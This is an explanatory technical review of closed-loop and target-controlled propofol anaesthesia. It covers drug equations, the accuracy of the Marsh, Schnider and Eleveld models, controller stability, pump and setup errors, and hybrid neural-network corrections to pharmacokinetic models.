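# Safety and robustness of machine-learned drug dosing in closed-loop anaesthesia

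## How anaesthetic infusions are controlled, and where learned models enter

Closed-loop anaesthesia automatically adjusts the dose of an anaesthetic drug during an operation, using repeated measurements of the drug's effect on the patient. Too much of the drug can dangerously lower a patient's blood pressure, and too little can leave the patient aware during surgery. Engineers have built these systems from fixed formulas for about thirty years. More recently, research groups have had computers learn part of the task from data: how the drug behaves in the body, how to convert the brain's electrical activity into a number, or what dose to give next.

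Most of this work concerns propofol, the most common intravenous anaesthetic, which anaesthetists usually combine with the painkiller remifentanil. Anaesthesia given entirely through a vein, without anaesthetic gas, is called total intravenous anaesthesia (TIVA).

### Two drugs and a moving dose

Propofol makes a patient unconscious by strengthening the effect of GABA, a transmitter that inhibits brain activity. *Clinical Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Propofol* (Sahinovic, Struys and Absalom, 2018) describes the drug's therapeutic margin as narrow. According to Pfizer's US label, *Prescribing Information*, anaesthesia usually begins within 40 seconds of injection, arterial pressure sometimes drops by more than 30%, and 12% of adults who received a standard induction dose stopped breathing for more than a minute.

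Remifentanil is an unusually short-lived opioid. Enzymes in blood and tissue break it down so quickly that its concentration halves 3 to 6 minutes after the infusion stops, however long the infusion has run. That figure comes from *Ultiva for Injection*, the 2004 label on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. Remifentanil also strengthens propofol's effect, so patients who receive both need less propofol to lose consciousness.

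No fixed rate of either drug suits a whole operation. Propofol moves from the blood into muscle and fat, quickly at first and then more slowly as those tissues fill, so a constant rate that is right at the start becomes too high later. Surgery raises the dose needed, because an incision rouses the patient. In one trial reported on the remifentanil label, doubling the infusion rate about five minutes before the most stressful part of the operation cut signs of light anaesthesia from 67% to 8% of patients having an abdominal hysterectomy. The lower rate was adequate for patients having a laminectomy, a back operation. Dose needs also vary between patients. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (Absalom and Schnider, 2025) cites records of more than 4,500 patients whose anaesthetists all aimed for the same depth of anaesthesia. The middle 95% of them had target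 propofol concentrations from 1.5 to 3.5 µg/ml.

### The drug equations

Pharmacokinetics (PK) describes how the body distributes and removes a drug, and pharmacodynamics (PD) how the drug's concentration produces its effect. The standard PK model of propofol has three compartments: a central one that includes the blood, one for tissues that fill quickly, and one for tissues that fill slowly. They are bookkeeping devices and do not match particular organs. In the concentration form that Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, use, the equations are:

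dCp/dt = u/V1 − (k10 + k12 + k13)·Cp + k12·C2 + k13·C3

dC2/dt = k21·(Cp − C2)

dC3/dt = k31·(Cp − C3)

A fourth equation covers the delay between blood and brain:

dCe/dt = ke0·(Cp − Ce)

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| u | infusion rate | mg/min |
| Cp | concentration in plasma (central compartment) | mg/L, the same as µg/ml |
| C2, C3 | concentrations in the fast and slow tissue compartments | mg/L |
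| Ce | effect-site concentration, the modelled concentration where the drug acts | mg/L |
| V1, V2, V3 | volumes of the three compartments | L |
| k10 | rate constant for removal from the body (clearance divided by V1) | per min |
| k12, k13 | rate constants for movement from the central compartment into the tissues | per min |
| k21, k31 | rate constants for movement back | per min |
| ke0 | rate constant for equilibration between plasma and effect site | per min |

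The Marsh model, one of the two adult propofol models in common clinical use, shows how the tissue terms affect the infusion rate. Its V1 is 0.228 L per kg of body weight, and its k10, k12, k13, k21 and k31 are 0.119, 0.112, 0.042, 0.055 and 0.0033 per minute. Suppose a first dose has just brought the plasma to 3 mg/L while the tissues are still empty. Holding that concentration takes V1·(k10 + k12 + k13)·Cp, or 187 µg/kg/min. Half an hour later the fast tissues are about 80% full and the rate has to fall to 122. Once both tissue compartments are full, the infusion only has to replace what the body removes, which is V1·k10·Cp, or 81. Most operations end before then, because the slow compartment has a time constant of about five hours. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* gives a similar schedule for adults who also breathe nitrous oxide, with 150 to 200 µg/kg/min for the first 10 to 15 minutes,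 a cut of 30% to 50% during the first half-hour, and then generally 50 to 100.

The effect-site equation accounts for the delay between a dose and its effect. Pfizer gives a half-time of 1 to 3 minutes for equilibration between blood and brain, which corresponds to a ke0 between about 0.7 and 0.2 per minute. The patient's present state, which a clinician or controller reacts to, therefore reflects doses given several minutes earlier.

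The most common measure of that state is the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity. A fully awake patient scores 100 and a brain with no activity scores 0. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60, since higher values carry a risk of awareness and lower ones mean deeper hypnosis than general anaesthesia normally calls for. An S-shaped curve, the Hill curve, links Ce to BIS. *Pharmacokinetic/Pharmacodynamic Anesthesia Model Incorporating psi-Caputo Fractional Derivatives* (2023) has the version for a single drug:

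BIS = E0·(1 − Ce^γ / (Ce^γ + EC50^γ))

Here E0 is the BIS of the awake patient, normally close to 100; EC50 is the effect-site concentration that produces half the maximum effect; and γ sets the steepness of the curve. A small change in concentration moves the BIS a lot near the middle of the curve but hardly at all at either end. The paediatric review *Propofol* matches the BIS range of 40 to 60 to propofol concentrations of 1.8 to 3.5 mg/L.

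With remifentanil in the picture, Raymond and colleagues add the two drugs together, each as a fraction of its own EC50:

U = Ce,propofol/EC50,propofol + Ce,remifentanil/EC50,remifentanil

BIS = E0·(1 − U^γ / (1 + U^γ))

If E0 is 100, the equation gives a BIS of 50 whenever U equals 1. This holds for any mix that adds up to 1, including one with almost no propofol. Clinically, not every such mix is acceptable. The remifentanil label warns against using the drug alone because it cannot guarantee loss of consciousness. A controller designed or trained on this equation therefore needs a further rule about the mix.

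### One dosing cycle, three ways

Suppose that twenty minutes into an operation the BIS climbs from 50 to 62.

With an ordinary pump, the anaesthetist reads the number and judges whether it is real by checking it against blood pressure, heart rate and what the surgeon is doing. If it is, the anaesthetist raises the infusion rate or gives a small extra dose of 25 to 50 mg, then checks the number again. Pfizer advises waiting 3 to 5 minutes between changes so that the effect can show. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* points out that an engineer would already call this a closed loop, with a human controller who acts at irregular intervals.

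In target-controlled infusion (TCI), the pump calculates the infusion rate. Before the operation the anaesthetist chose a drug model, entered the patient's details (weight, and for some models age, height and sex) and set a target concentration, say 3 µg/ml. Since then the pump has been solving the equations above and lowering its rate as the modelled tissues fill. It doesn't respond when the BIS reaches 62, because it takes no measurements from the patient. The anaesthetist raises the target to 3.5, and the pump calculates a short burst of drug followed by a new declining rate. If the target is the effect-site concentration rather than the plasma concentration, the pump holds the plasma concentration above the target for a while to raise the brain concentration faster, and ke0 determines how far above. Absalom and Schnider think TCI is useful because it makes it easy to find the concentration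 each patient needs by trial, and they put little weight on how well the model predicts that concentration beforehand.

In closed-loop control, the monitor sends the 62 to a controller, an algorithm that compares it with the target of 50 and raises the dose within seconds, then repeats the process with the next reading. The controller can set either an infusion rate or, as in many of the earlier systems, a new target for a TCI pump. The CONCERT-CL system uses the second approach, with a BIS-guided loop on top of TCI. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of this system with 180 patients. An anaesthetist still has to supervise. Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*, stress that controllers in all such loops can add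 drug but cannot remove it. After an overdose, the most a controller can do is stop the pump and wait.

### What the controller computes

The simplest controller in use is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. At each step it takes the error, here 62 minus 50, and adds up three terms:

u = KP·e + KI·∫e dt + KD·de/dt

KP, KI and KD are fixed weights that the designer tunes. The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to accumulated error, so a BIS stuck at 55 for ten minutes eventually raises the dose even though 55 is not far off. The third responds to the trend and adds drug early if the BIS is rising fast. A final step limits the result to the pump's range, from zero to its maximum rate. Designers also cap the accumulated sum, since otherwise it would keep growing while the pump was at its limit and cause an overdose afterwards.

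A PID controller needs no drug model, but according to *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, it may oscillate around the target, responds late to abrupt changes, and may behave erratically when artefacts interrupt the BIS signal.

At each step of model predictive control (MPC), the controller estimates the current drug concentrations, uses the drug equations to predict the BIS over the coming minutes for different series of infusion rates, and picks the series with the lowest penalty. The penalty typically combines distance from the target BIS with the size of the changes in rate, and the controller considers only rates within the pump's and the clinician's limits. It applies only the first rate in the chosen series, then takes a new reading and plans again.

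*Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a controller can depend on its model. The design inverts the Hill curve so that the controller steers U, a linear function of the two concentrations, and it treats the slow drift of drug to and from muscle and fat as a constant disturbance. The controller plans changes in infusion rate instead of absolute rates, so it doesn't have to calculate the exact steady dose for a patient whose true parameters are unknown. It works from estimated concentrations, whereas the group's 2025 version assumed that the concentration in every compartment could be measured without error. In 1,000 simulated patients, it settled closer to the target than a benchmark MPC and coped acceptably with surgical disturbances. The test was fairly easy, though, because the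 patients were simulated with the same kind of PK and PD equations that the controller uses.

### Where a learned component can sit

The control methods described so far use no machine learning beyond ordinary curve fitting. A learned component can be added at four places, and how its errors reach the patient depends on where it is added.

| Place | Takes in | Gives out | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
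| Drug model | past doses, patient's age, weight and so on | estimated concentration or BIS | skews every dose that depends on the estimate |
| Controller | BIS, recent doses, target | next dose | sends a wrong dose to the pump |
| Sensor algorithm | raw EEG | depth-of-anaesthesia number | makes a sound controller treat a state the patient is not in |
| Forecasting or safety layer | recent doses and readings | predicted BIS, a warning, or a block on a dose | misses a danger or interrupts a good dose |

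Researchers have tried machine learning on the drug model for longer than on other parts of the system. Absalom and Schnider describe a 2009 comparison for remifentanil in which a neural network's parameters performed better than those from the conventional statistical method, the average of the two performed best, and a different learning technique performed poorly. In 2018 Lee and colleagues trained a deep network to predict the BIS directly from the infusion rates of both drugs. Its predictions were better than those from the standard PK and PD equations used in sequence.

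Forecasting uses similar networks. *A Transformer-based Prediction Method for Depth of Anesthesia During Target-controlled Infusion* (2023) describes a network that predicts the next BIS value from the last 30 minutes of propofol and remifentanil infusion. Such a network counts as a drug model if a controller computes doses from its output, and as a forecaster if the output only appears on a screen. In the first case an error changes the dose, while in the second the anaesthetist has a chance to disregard the output. BIS monitors, which serve as the sensor, already condense the EEG into one imperfect number, and Absalom and Schnider suggest that artificial intelligence may help to assess the drug's effect better.

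Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. The program receives an observation, such as the current BIS and the recent doses, chooses a dose, and gets a score that is high if the BIS then lies near the target. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the mapping from observations to doses, to raise the total score over a whole operation, because a dose takes minutes to show its effect. Since a program cannot learn by trial and error on patients, developers use simulated patients or offline RL, which learns only from records of what clinicians did. Schamberg and colleagues, whose work Absalom and Schnider review, trained a policy that sets the effect-site target for a TCI model, and it outperformed a PID controller on simulated data. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized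 Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) instead trains a policy on clinical records. It also describes an earlier project that learned a patient simulator from such records and then trained a policy inside it. The score needs to be chosen as carefully as the data, because if it counts only the BIS, training does not teach the policy to protect the patient's blood pressure.

### Practice in late 2026

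In October 2026, Castañeda and colleagues described learned controllers as under active investigation. TCI is already routine in much of the world. In the United Kingdom, the share of patients receiving TIVA rose from 8% in 2013 to 27% in 2021, and Absalom and Schnider put the share of British TIVA that uses TCI at about 70%. The models in TCI pumps are also changing. Fresenius Kabi's *Introducing the Eleveld TCI model* advertises a pump with the Eleveld model. The model's developers fitted its propofol version to data from 1,033 people, from newborns to 88-year-olds.

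The United States is the large exception, because TCI is not approved there. The specialists in TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* podcast on TCI, from November, attribute this mainly to money, since a company would have to invest in an application to the FDA. American anaesthetists can, however, use end-tidal control, which automates the delivery of inhaled anaesthetic. TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* episode on this technique describes how the clinician sets a target that allows for the patient's age, the machine adjusts the vapour and the flow of fresh gas, and the automation disengages when conditions become unsafe. Inhaled anaesthetic has an advantage over propofol because the machine can measure the gas in each exhaled breath, so the loop runs on a measured concentration. Propofol also appears in the breath, but only at a few parts per billion. Sahinovic and colleagues mention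 a certified device that can detect it, but a TCI pump uses a calculated concentration.

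## What happens to a patient when the drug model is wrong

A TCI pump displays an estimated propofol concentration. To check its accuracy, researchers draw blood at set times during an infusion and compare the measured concentrations with the pump's estimates. Errors of 20% to 30% are common. Anaesthetists can tolerate them because they adjust the dose to the patient anyway. Larger errors and errors in the first few minutes are more dangerous.

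### How researchers measure the error

Each blood sample gives one performance error (PE):

PE = 100% × (measured concentration − predicted concentration) / predicted concentration

A positive error means the drug concentration in the patient's blood is higher than the pump displays. Researchers summarise each patient's errors in four numbers. *External validation of the modified Marsh and Schnider models* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. Suppose the pump predicts 3 mg/L throughout, and five hourly samples contain 2.1, 2.4, 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9 mg/L. The errors are −30%, −20%, +10%, +20% and +30%.

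| Summary | Calculation for one patient | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (median performance error) | median of the errors | whether the patient tends to have more or less drug than predicted | +10% |
| Inaccuracy (median absolute performance error) | median of the errors without their signs | typical size of the error | 20% |
| Wobble | median distance of the errors from the patient's own bias | how much the error varies within the patient | 20% |
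| Divergence | slope of the unsigned errors against time | whether predictions get worse during the infusion | 0% per hour |

Four of the five predictions here were wrong by 20% or more, yet the bias looks harmless. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out across a group of patients. In *Clinical Validation of the Covariates Pharmacokinetic Model for Propofol* (Hawthorne, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), a newer model had a bias of −14% in women and +19% in men, but only +9% overall.

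There is no firm line between acceptable and unacceptable error. Lee and colleagues cite limits of 10–20% for bias and 20–30% for inaccuracy. *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs* (Vandemoortele, Hannivoort and colleagues, 2022) gives 20% as the usual limit for inaccuracy. None of the three main propofol models met that limit in the two adult comparisons below.

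### The Marsh, Schnider and Eleveld models

The Marsh model scales every volume to body weight and does not adjust for age, height or sex. It derives from a study of eighteen patients by Gepts and colleagues. Marsh's version enlarged the central volume to 0.228 L/kg, and Absalom, Mani and colleagues found no published reason for the change (*Pharmacokinetic models for propofol*, 2009). The data behind the model's original ke0 of 0.26 per minute are also unpublished. A "modified Marsh" model uses a ke0 of 1.2 per minute, which predicts the timing of the effect better.

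Schnider's model comes from 24 volunteers aged 25 to 81 who weighed 44 to 123 kg. Its central volume is 4.27 L for everyone. The fast tissue volume shrinks with age, and clearance depends on weight, height and lean body mass.

The Eleveld model draws on 30 studies and more than 15,000 blood samples, from people weighing between 680 g and 160 kg, but Absalom and Schnider advise against using it above a body mass index (BMI, weight in kg divided by the square of height in metres) of 40. The pump also has a yes-or-no setting for whether the patient is receiving an opioid. Selecting yes lowers the modelled clearance by about 10% at age 35 and 18% at age 70, according to *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model* (Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues, 2026). The setting has only two options because the original studies didn't record opioid doses precisely enough to support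 more.

Hawthorne and colleagues compared all three models on the same blood samples. They gave 40 adults propofol for 45 minutes before surgery, then used the pump's record of each infusion to calculate what each model would have predicted. Lee and colleagues randomised 48 adults having abdominal surgery to a pump running either the modified Marsh or the Schnider model. The infusions lasted almost four hours on average. *Prospective clinical validation of the Eleveld propofol pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model in general anaesthesia* (Vellinga, Hannivoort and colleagues, 2021) is the main test of the Eleveld model and covered 25 patients in each of four groups. Chatzistavridis and colleagues summarise its results.

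| Model | Patients | Study | Bias | Inaccuracy | Wobble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 40 adults | Hawthorne and colleagues | +18% | 34% | 17% |
| Schnider | the same 40 | Hawthorne and colleagues | +9% | 22% | 13% |
| Eleveld | the same 40 | Hawthorne and colleagues | +15% | 26% | 13% |
| Modified Marsh | 24 adults | Lee and colleagues | +16% | 24% | 12% |
| Schnider | 24 adults | Lee and colleagues | +17% | 27% | 9% |
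| Eleveld | children, adults, obese adults (25 each) | Vellinga and colleagues | within ±20% | below 30% | – |
| Eleveld | 25 older patients | Vellinga and colleagues | −27% | below 30% | – |

Hawthorne's figures are for arterial blood, where the Marsh model was significantly less accurate than the other two. There was no such difference in venous blood. Divergence was slightly negative for both of Lee's models, meaning their predictions became slightly more accurate during the operation. Bias depended more on the target than on the model. It was 4% to 7% at targets of 2 to 3 µg/ml and 25% to 28% at targets of 3.5 to 5 µg/ml.

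*Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol* (Šafránková and Bruthans, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no model that was best for everyone. The Eleveld model did worst in older patients, and the Marsh and Schnider models did better in that group. By the usual sign convention, the older patients had less drug than the Eleveld model predicted.

Medians also don't show how large the error was for patients at the extremes. With the Marsh model, individual bias in Hawthorne's group ranged from −44% to +112%, so one patient had little more than half the predicted concentration and another had more than double.

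### Three errors worked through

If a patient's true clearance is 30% below the model's, the drug concentration eventually settles 43% above target. Once the tissues are full, the infusion rate equals clearance times concentration, so a pump set for the higher clearance produces 1/0.7 of the target concentration. The error builds slowly. With Marsh's values for everything else, it is about 20% after half an hour and 26% after an hour, because muscle and fat are still absorbing part of the excess. The opioid question on the Eleveld pump can cause the same kind of error. If an anaesthetist answers no for a 70-year-old whose clearance matches the opioid setting, the concentration drifts towards 22% above target.

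When a pump targets the plasma concentration, its first dose is the target times the model's central volume (V1). For a 70 kg adult and a propofol target of 3 mg/L, that dose is about 13 mg with Schnider's volume of 4.27 L and 48 mg with Marsh's 16 L. Schnider's dose would bring the plasma to only 0.8 mg/L if Marsh's volume were right, and Marsh's dose would bring it to 11 mg/L if Schnider's were right. These figures are limits on the error, not forecasts, because neither volume is a measurable organ and real blood takes time to mix. Absalom, Mani and colleagues recommend using Schnider's model almost only with an effect-site target, which makes the pump give a larger first dose.

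**Lean mass.** Schnider's model calculates a man's lean body mass (LBM) from weight W in kg and height H in cm:

LBM = 1.1·W − 128·(W/H)²

The squared term eventually wins. For a man 170 cm tall, the result peaks at 68 kg when he weighs about 124 kg, then falls, and would reach zero at 248 kg. Behboudifar and Jing (2025), in *Whale Optimization Algorithms based fractional order fuzzy PID controller*, give the model's clearance in litres per minute:

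CL = 1.89 + 0.0456·(W − 77) + 0.0264·(H − 177) − 0.0681·(LBM − 59)

Lean body mass (LBM) has a negative coefficient in the model's clearance equation, so when LBM falls, the modelled clearance rises and the pump infuses more drug. One manufacturer responded by holding LBM at its peak value. Another manufacturer's pump does not accept a weight above the one at which LBM peaks.

| Weight of a 170 cm man | LBM by the formula | Clearance, original | Clearance, LBM held at peak | Maintenance rate at 3 mg/L, original and held |
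|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 68 kg | 3.0 L/min | 3.0 L/min | 9 and 9 mg/min |
| 160 kg | 63 kg | 5.2 L/min | 4.9 L/min | 16 and 15 mg/min |
| 200 kg | 43 kg | 8.4 L/min | 6.7 L/min | 25 and 20 mg/min |

The well-known lean-mass flaw accounts for only a small part of the rise in clearance between 120 and 160 kg. Most of the rise comes from the plain weight term, which is linear and is extrapolated beyond the heaviest volunteer's weight. The remedy does not change that term, so clearance still rises by 60%. The Eleveld model scales clearance to the power ¾ of body size, which would give a rise of about 24% for the same step in weight. Vandemoortele and colleagues explain that the flaw went unnoticed because nobody in Schnider's data had a BMI above 32. This is distribution shift in a model with a handful of parameters that can all be inspected.

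### From a wrong concentration to harm

Propofol relaxes blood vessels and weakens the heartbeat, so an overdose lowers blood pressure. The link between low pressure and lasting injury is less certain. *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (Nagaraj, Chindula and Das, 2026) uses the common definition of low pressure, a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute, and cites studies that link it to heart injury, kidney injury and delirium. These links are associations, and frailty may explain part of them, because frail patients are prone to both low pressure and complications.

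The same paper tested whether drug concentrations help to forecast low blood pressure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the forecast scored 0.74 with the modelled propofol and remifentanil concentrations and 0.71 without them. The concentrations therefore provide some early warning, but less than the blood-pressure and heart-rate readings do.

Older patients are at particular risk because the Marsh model tends to under-predict their plasma concentrations and they also need less drug. In the Eleveld model, the effect-site concentration that produces half the maximum effect is 3.4 µg/ml at age 20 and 2.3 µg/ml at age 80. An anaesthetist who gives an 80-year-old the 20-year-old's target therefore sets a concentration 48% too high. If the actual concentration were also 18% above that target, it would be about 75% too high. Absalom, Mani and colleagues report that anaesthetists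 learned of this risk when elderly patients developed unstable circulation after TCI pumps came onto the market. They describe similar trouble at induction when anaesthetists entered the full weight of severely obese patients into the Marsh model. Both reports rest on clinical experience and give no rates.

A national British audit of cardiac arrests around surgery found a higher rate with TIVA than with inhaled anaesthetic. Absalom and Schnider report that reviewers judged care before the arrest to be poor in more than half of the arrests in which TIVA may have played a role. The faults included failing to fit the dose to the patient. Some of these patients had received hand-set infusions or repeated injections without TCI, and reviewers thought this had also contributed. Since anaesthetists choose the technique to suit the patient, the higher rate does not prove that TIVA caused the extra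 arrests.

Very high concentrations also suppress brain activity. In burst suppression, the EEG alternates between flat stretches and short bursts. Chatzistavridis and colleagues describe a trial in carotid-artery surgery in which patients reached this state at a median effect-site concentration of 6.0 µg/ml. A patient with a target of 4 µg/ml and an error of +50% would reach that concentration. Anaesthetists sometimes produce burst suppression deliberately, so it is better evidence of a high concentration than of injury.

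Too much drug also delays waking. Lee's patients woke 7 to 8 minutes after the infusion stopped, when their measured propofol concentration had fallen to about 0.96 µg/ml. An hour after the stop, it was still 0.59 µg/ml. Because the drug equations are linear, a patient with 43% more propofol throughout would reach 0.96 only when an average patient had reached 0.67, which happens between 8 minutes and an hour after the stop. As a rough estimate, this could lengthen the wait from a few minutes to half an hour. If slow clearance caused the excess, the wait would be even longer.

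With too little drug, the patient may move or become aware. An error of −44%, the worst case from Hawthorne's group, would leave a patient with a target of 2 µg/ml at 1.1 µg/ml, close to the concentration at which Lee's patients woke. Movement gives the team some warning, unless the patient has had a muscle relaxant. An earlier British audit, also observational, found accidental awareness more often with intravenous than with inhaled anaesthesia. Its case reviews found that inadequate knowledge and experience contributed to many cases and that several were preventable.

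### When the pump or its settings are wrong

In 2025 the anaesthetist Nicolas Milliet noticed that a B. Braun pump had calculated a suspiciously small opening dose for his patient, who was 63, weighed 100 kg and had a BMI above 30. The pump gave 162 mg, while a simulator gave 192 mg. *Identification of an error in the implementation of the Eleveld model* (Milliet, 2025) reports that he and two colleagues then compared the pump with the simulator over a range of weights and found that the dose dropped abruptly as soon as BMI passed 30. The software was replacing the patient's weight with a reduced one. Anaesthetists use that adjustment with the Marsh model, but the Eleveld model already allows for obesity and needs the actual weight. The manufacturer acknowledged the error and planned an update. *Propofol pump software error*, a safety alert from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists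 (ANZCA), warned that anaesthetists might be underdosing patients without knowing it.

Human error in setting up a pump is probably more common. Hawthorne and colleagues had to exclude data from 11 of their 40 patients from the main analysis, ten because someone had set up the TCI device wrongly and one because of a programming mistake. These errors happened even though this was a research study with at least two trained staff looking after each patient.

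The choice of model can also cause mistakes, because the same target produces different doses under different models. *A Clinical Comparative Study of Schnider and Eleveld Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Models for Propofol* warns that an anaesthetist who switches from Schnider to Eleveld and keeps the old target may overdose the patient. Two pumps can also give different doses under the same model. Absalom, Mani and colleagues found that two manufacturers had implemented Schnider's effect-site targeting differently, so the initial doses differed noticeably in young, tall, obese patients.

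The first commercial TCI pumps accepted only prefilled propofol syringes, which they recognised automatically. A second processor recalculated the concentration from the motor's movement and shut the pump down if the two results differed. Later "open" pumps accept ordinary syringes and any drug. If someone loads 2% propofol into a pump set for 1%, the patient gets double the dose and the display looks normal. If the line comes loose, the modelled concentration rises while the patient's falls. Under British guidelines drawn up after the awareness audit, anaesthetists should check the drug and the model, and keep the line and cannula in view. Absalom and Schnider conclude that complications during TIVA come more often from skipped checks and lack of knowledge than from an inaccurate model.

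### Fitting the model to the patient's own blood

Absalom and Schnider describe a study that used a bedside analyser to measure patients' propofol during the operation and correct the model. A Bayesian algorithm started from the population's volumes and clearances and adjusted them to fit samples from the first hour, weighing the new measurements against what was already known about patients in general. In the second hour the bias was smaller, but precision was worse, and neither depth of anaesthesia nor blood pressure was steadier.

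One possible reason is that the patient changes. An anxious patient arrives with a fast heart rate and high blood flow, both of which drop after induction, so samples from the first hour partly reflect conditions that no longer hold. When Schnider gave the same volunteers propofol twice, a week apart, the results differed about as much between sessions as between people. Adjusting for age and build only reduced the model's inaccuracy from 24% to 17.4%.

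The other reason is that patients respond differently to the same concentration. In a study by Coetzee and colleagues, patients needed targets anywhere from 2 to 6 µg/ml. The Eleveld model's predictions of BIS were almost right on average, but the error for individual readings ranged over roughly 27 points either way, which is wider than the target band of 40 to 60. Most of that spread would remain even with a perfect PK model, so Absalom and Schnider expect little from refining the drug equations further.

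### What feedback repairs and what it makes worse

A closed-loop controller adjusts the dose according to the drug's measured effect. If a patient's clearance is 30% lower than the model assumes, propofol slowly builds up, the BIS falls and the controller cuts the infusion. It does this whether the cause is slow clearance, a sensitive brain or a syringe of the wrong strength. Errors like these develop over tens of minutes, so the controller has time to make many corrections. This may be why one simulation study in Šafránková and Bruthans's review found three drug models equivalent, with or without feedback.

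Induction is too fast for feedback to correct errors in the drug model. For a 70 kg adult and an effect-site target of 4 µg/ml, the first dose is 77 mg with Schnider's model, 98 mg with modified Marsh and 172 mg with Marsh's original ke0. The effect of a single dose peaks after about 1.6 minutes, so most of the drug is in the body before the brain reacts. In Lee's study, patients on modified Marsh lost consciousness after 58 seconds on average, with a measured plasma concentration of 9.9 µg/ml against a target of 3 to 3.5 µg/ml. Patients on Schnider's model took five minutes to lose consciousness, with a concentration of 2.7 µg/ml. Ten minutes into the infusion, both groups were at about 3.8 µg/ml, so the models differed most in the early period, when feedback was least able to correct the dose.

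Feedback can also turn a modest error into a swing. Suppose a controller removes the error at a rate proportional to the reading from T minutes ago:

dx/dt = −K·x(t − T)

Here x is the distance from the target and K is the strength of the correction, which includes the patient's sensitivity to the drug. The error fades smoothly when K·T is below 0.37, oscillates but dies out between 0.37 and 1.57, and oscillates more and more widely above 1.57. If K is 0.2 per minute and the delay T is 1.5 minutes, K·T is 0.3 and the error fades smoothly. With a delay of 3 minutes, K·T is 0.6 and the BIS swings before it settles. If the patient is also three times as sensitive as the designer allowed for, K·T is 1.8, and the controller alternates between too much propofol and too little until the pump reaches its limits. Real loops have more lags than this equation, but in them too, a controller that reacts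 quickly enough to help an average patient may be unstable in a sensitive or slow-responding one.

Feedback cannot correct for a disconnected line. The BIS rises and the controller raises the rate, but the extra propofol leaks out instead of reaching the patient. If someone then reconnects the line before resetting the controller, the patient receives propofol at the high rate the controller had reached.

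## Hybrid models that correct a drug equation with a neural network

Feedback comes too late to correct the first dose of propofol, so induction depends on the drug model. Several research groups are trying to improve such models by building hybrid models, which keep the standard equations and add a neural network trained to correct them.

### Why combine the two

Compartment equations behave predictably even in patients unlike those whose data were used to fit them. In the three-compartment model, at any age or weight, a concentration can't fall below zero, drug leaves the blood only by entering tissue or leaving the body, and doubling every dose doubles every concentration. The usual fault of these equations is bias. An equation with the wrong form errs in the same direction in every patient of a given kind, and refitting it to more data still leaves part of the error.

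A neural network has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit almost any pattern in its training data, but it is much less reliable outside those data. If a network learns how fast propofol leaves the blood from patients aged 18 to 60, many different curves will fit those patients equally well but give different predictions for an 80-year-old, and nothing in the training favours the right one. Equations can also be wrong outside the data they were fitted to, as Schnider's clearance is in very heavy men, but anyone can use the formula to calculate where the errors occur.

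Most hybrids use a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a network takes the present state, the dose and the patient's details and returns a rate of change. In a hybrid, the drug equations supply part of this rate and the network supplies the rest. A numerical solver then adds up the changes over time. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so a small error in the rate can grow. *A Transformer-based Prediction Method for Depth of Anesthesia During Target-controlled Infusion* instead uses a network to correct the BIS value calculated from the drug equations, and passes the corrected series to the forecaster as background.

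### Four terms and a frozen equation

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, build the rate of change from four terms. In simplified notation:

dX/dt = M0 + N0 + (M1 + N1)·u

X is the patient's state (the drug in each compartment and at the effect site) and u is the infusion rate.

| | From the drug equations | From a network |
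|---|---|---|
| Change that happens even with the pump off | M0 | N0 |
| Change per unit of drug infused | M1 | N1 |

A network that took the state and the dose together as input could fit its data while confusing the drug's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. Giving each its own term makes them harder to confuse, which matters when the model has to predict the result of a dose nobody gave.

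For propofol, the M terms come from Schnider's model. Meir and colleagues work with the amount of drug in the central compartment, A1, so that the plasma concentration Cp is A1/V1:

dA1/dt = −(k10 + k12 + k13)·A1 + k21·A2 + k31·A3 + N0 + (1 + N1)·u

dCe/dt = S·ke0·(Cp − Ce) + N2

S and N2 are also network outputs. S shortens or lengthens the delay between blood and brain, and N2 adds a further correction. Every network takes the time, the drug amounts, the effect-site concentration and the patient's details as inputs. The two tissue equations are unchanged from Schnider's model, because the tissues exchange drug only with the central compartment, and correcting that compartment's equation should be enough to correct Cp.

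N1 can compensate for a wrong central volume. Suppose the true volume is 6 L rather than the 4.27 L in Schnider's model. A 30 mg bolus then raises the plasma concentration by 5 mg/L, but Schnider's model predicts a rise of 7 mg/L. If N1 is −0.29, the hybrid model treats the bolus as about 21 mg and predicts the correct rise of 5 mg/L.

These corrections remove some of the guarantees of the original equations. N0 can make modelled drug appear in the blood, or vanish from it, while the pump is off. If N1 fell below −1, more propofol would lower the modelled concentration. Doubling the doses may no longer double the concentrations, so the software cannot use the standard TCI calculation and has to search among doses instead. The only limit Meir and colleagues describe is that S must stay positive.

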